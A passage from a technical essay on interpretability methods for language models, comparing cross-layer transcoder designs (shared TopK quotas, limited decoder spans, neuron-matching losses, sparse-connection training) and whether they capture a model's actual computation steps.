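| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.85 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.96 |

With a separate tanh for each layer, the feature incurs the same penalty as nine single-layer features. This removes the incentive to skip steps, but also much of the incentive to merge a feature that the model really builds up over nine layers. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this penalty.

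Only the online commenter has reported trying summed lengths. In that trial, on Qwen 3, L0 by layer changed little, as we would expect from the table if most active features were strong. The range of decoder lengths also grew, which made c harder to set, and the commenter suggested adding a term that penalises decoder length directly. The comment gives no figures, and L0 by layer is only an indirect sign of skipped steps, so the trial doesn't rule out an improvement in the circuits.

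### Sharing one quota among the layers

Another change replaces the penalty with a fixed quota of active features. One version, Cross-Layer TopK, ranks the features of all layers together for each token and keeps the top 360, so the transcoder can use more features in layers that are hard to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues, who introduced it, compared it with three other cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. The table below includes two of the three. One of these two, Per-Layer TopK, is named for its quota of 10 features in every layer, but its features also write to later layers.

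| | Active features | Reconstruction error | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 |

The gain over Per-Layer TopK is modest on average. In a separate set of runs, Zhuo and colleagues found that error is proportional to k^−0.13, where k is the average number of active features per layer. By that rule, raising the per-layer quota from 10 to about 12 would reduce the error as much as sharing the quota does. The gain is larger, at 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, in layers 15 to 19, which are the hardest to reconstruct.

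The third alternative, which also shares the quota among tokens, worked less well in practice. Its error was 26.98% in training, when it selected the strongest features across a whole batch. Outside training it had to use a fixed threshold for each feature, and the error rose to 29.04%.

These results show better reconstruction and more complete graphs, but Zhuo and colleagues did not test whether the circuits were faithful. Early layers still received more features than their difficulty suggests they need, which Zhuo and colleagues link to how easily early features can write to later layers.

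The ranking may contribute to this. It multiplies a feature's strength by the length of its joined decoder vectors, so a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers ranks as high as a feature three times as strong that writes one to a single layer. A longer decoder raises a feature's rank, whereas in a penalty it counts against the feature, so switching to summed lengths in the ranking would make the problem worse by increasing the factor from three to nine.

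Lange and colleagues also considered penalising large differences in L0 between layers, but warned that this could force spurious features into layers that do little. Per-Layer TopK already gives every layer the same L0, but the later features could still make small corrections to what early features have written instead of representing the model's steps.

### Limiting how far a feature can write

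Lange and colleagues also suggest letting each feature write only to a few nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a full cross-layer transcoder needs 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 decoder matrices. With five decoders per feature, it needs 390, slightly fewer than 80 × 5 because the last four layers have fewer than five layers left to write to. The reduction is smaller in a shallower model. For the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, a span of five reduces the total number of matrices, including encoders, from 377 to 146.

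This prevents a layer-1 feature from writing directly to layer 40. But a feature that persists through all 80 layers then needs at least 16 copies, compared with 80 for per-layer transcoders. If several layers within the span jointly compute one feature, the transcoder can still represent it once.

A limited span doesn't rule out skipped steps. The Boolean model has only two layers, so any span of two or more would allow the same lookup table. When a computation is spread over many layers, the original inputs may still be in the residual stream at layer 36, where a new feature could read them and write the answer for layer 40 without using the model's intermediate result. Per-layer transcoders, which have a span of one, could do this too.

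Nobody appears to have published a comparison of different spans. The nearest example is *Chessformer* (2026), which trains a cross-layer transcoder on two adjacent layers of a chess model, with a reconstruction error of 1.6%. The researchers chose two layers to save compute and because early checks suggested these were the most interpretable. The transcoder doesn't cover the rest of the model, so its low error is little evidence of how well a short span would work across all layers.

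A useful test would be to train transcoders with spans of one, five and all layers on a model with two known steps eight layers apart. If only the full-span transcoder skips the second step, limiting the span has worked. If the five-layer transcoder skips it too, features in later layers are probably reading the original inputs again.

### Rewarding agreement with the model's neurons

The changes so far make skipping less attractive or harder, but none rewards a transcoder for resembling the model inside. Lange and colleagues suggest rewarding features whose activity correlates with that of real neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried three related methods on single-layer transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

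- Neuron initialisation starts each encoder vector near a neuron's input direction instead of at random.
- Parent neurons assign 16 features to each neuron and let them fire only when that neuron is among the most active.
- A combination loss rewards each feature for having encoder and decoder vectors close to a weighted sum of four neurons' weights.

With neuron initialisation, the share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Training also converged faster and left fewer dead features. But the transcoder's responses to small changes hardly became more like the real layer's, as measured by Jacobian similarity. In the table, lower is better for error and KL divergence, and higher is better for Jacobian similarity.

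| | Active features | Error | KL divergence | Jacobian similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32 | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Neuron initialisation | 32 | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| Parent neurons | 32 | 0.221 | 1.15 | 0.230 |
| Combination loss | 32 | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 |
| Standard | 64 | 0.166 | 0.77 | 0.276 |

Doubling the number of active features raised the similarity about four times as much as the best of the three methods did. The high agreement in weights may largely reflect where the features started. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's standard TopK runs, features that matched no neuron ended with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions, so training had often moved them only partly away from those directions. If a feature starts at a neuron and is still there after training, that is weak evidence that it needed to be there. Jacobian matching would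 directly reward the transcoder for responding to input changes as the model does, and according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, it should bring the transcoder's procedure closer to the model's.

A circuit can also be harder to read when its features match single neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and none represents red alone. One also fires on "transparent", another on colour words in general, and the third on similar-sounding words such as "ted". A standard transcoder learned a feature that fires most strongly on "red", with a decoder close to a combination of four neurons (cosine similarity 0.85, against 0.73 for the best single neuron). The combination loss is meant to allow such features, but it often moved features towards their closest single neuron.

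None of these trials used a cross-layer transcoder. A neuron writes only at its own layer, so rewarding features for matching a single neuron would push a cross-layer transcoder towards a per-layer design. A small group of neurons in neighbouring layers might be a better target, but the group would have to exclude neurons that compute a later step, and the transcoder fails to separate earlier steps from later ones.

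### Training for sparse connections

The most ambitious redesign limits how many earlier features each feature can depend on. One researcher trained cross-layer transcoders this way for the six-layer Pythia-70M, with sparse autoencoders for the attention layers. A later feature t receives

Σ_s m(s→t) · w(s→t) · a_s

where a_s is the strength of earlier feature s, w(s→t) is the weight between the two features, and m(s→t) is either 0 or 1. Training learns which connections to keep, and the choice is the same for every input. (Farnik and colleagues' Jacobian term, by contrast, lets the important connections differ from token to token.)

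The transcoder runs in two ways during training. In the ordinary run, its features take the original model's activations as input. In the sparse run, their only inputs are the outputs of the permitted features and a direct contribution from the starting vectors. The loss favors good reconstruction in both runs, agreement between them, and fewer connections. The ordinary run is included partly to keep the sparse run from learning a different mechanism.

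Error fell as the number of connections rose, but it levelled off while still high, because errors build up from layer to layer even with every connection available. Many features were dead, as were many in the standard dictionaries trained for comparison. In a run with a median of about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections made sense, such as a feature for capitalised words after "of", but others had no discernible pattern. The researcher doubted that the connections gave much more insight than the largest weights in an ordinary transcoder would, and expected obvious benefits only below about 20 connections.

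More fundamentally, the dictionaries sometimes missed the direction that mattered for the next step. For example, a later feature might depend on whether the text mentions an animal, while the dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards, cats and other animals. The later feature then needs hundreds of connections instead of one. Training dictionaries to keep broad features alongside narrow ones might help, but a model may use both "animal" and "elephant", and a transcoder that activates both can count the same content twice.

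Penalizing the number of connections between features could also encourage the fault it is meant to fix. In the Boolean model, the faithful circuit has four connections, from e, f, g and h to i. The lookup table has none, because its first-layer features read the inputs and write the final answer directly. The penalty would therefore favour the lookup table unless something else in the loss discouraged it.

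The method also takes a lot of computation. With 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, there are 325 pairs of layers and about 87 billion possible connections between MLP features alone. Keeping 1,000 candidates per feature, as the researcher suggests, would reduce this to about 426 million.

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) used less compute to learn connected features. They trained the features at each layer to predict which features would be active at the next one, working backwards from the model's output. Training took about 1.5 times as long as for a sparse autoencoder. Across eight models with up to about 2 billion parameters, they report closer correspondence between adjacent layers than in comparable baselines, including a cross-layer transcoder. They acknowledge that this measure overlaps with the training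 objective, and treat their intervention and ablation results as the main independent evidence.

Each set of features predicts only the features at the next layer, so no feature can write directly to a distant layer. But training still rewards prediction, so if a director's name usually accompanies praise, a name feature at one layer can help predict a praise feature at the next, whether or not the model connects them. The method could therefore reduce skipped steps but leave spurious correlations in place.

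Researchers can also build the sparsity into the language model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. This requires training a new model, whose circuits don't explain an existing one. The paper also describes training a sparse model together with linear maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing model. That would bring the explanation closer to the existing model, but the sparse model would again be an imitation, and researchers would have to test its faithfulness.
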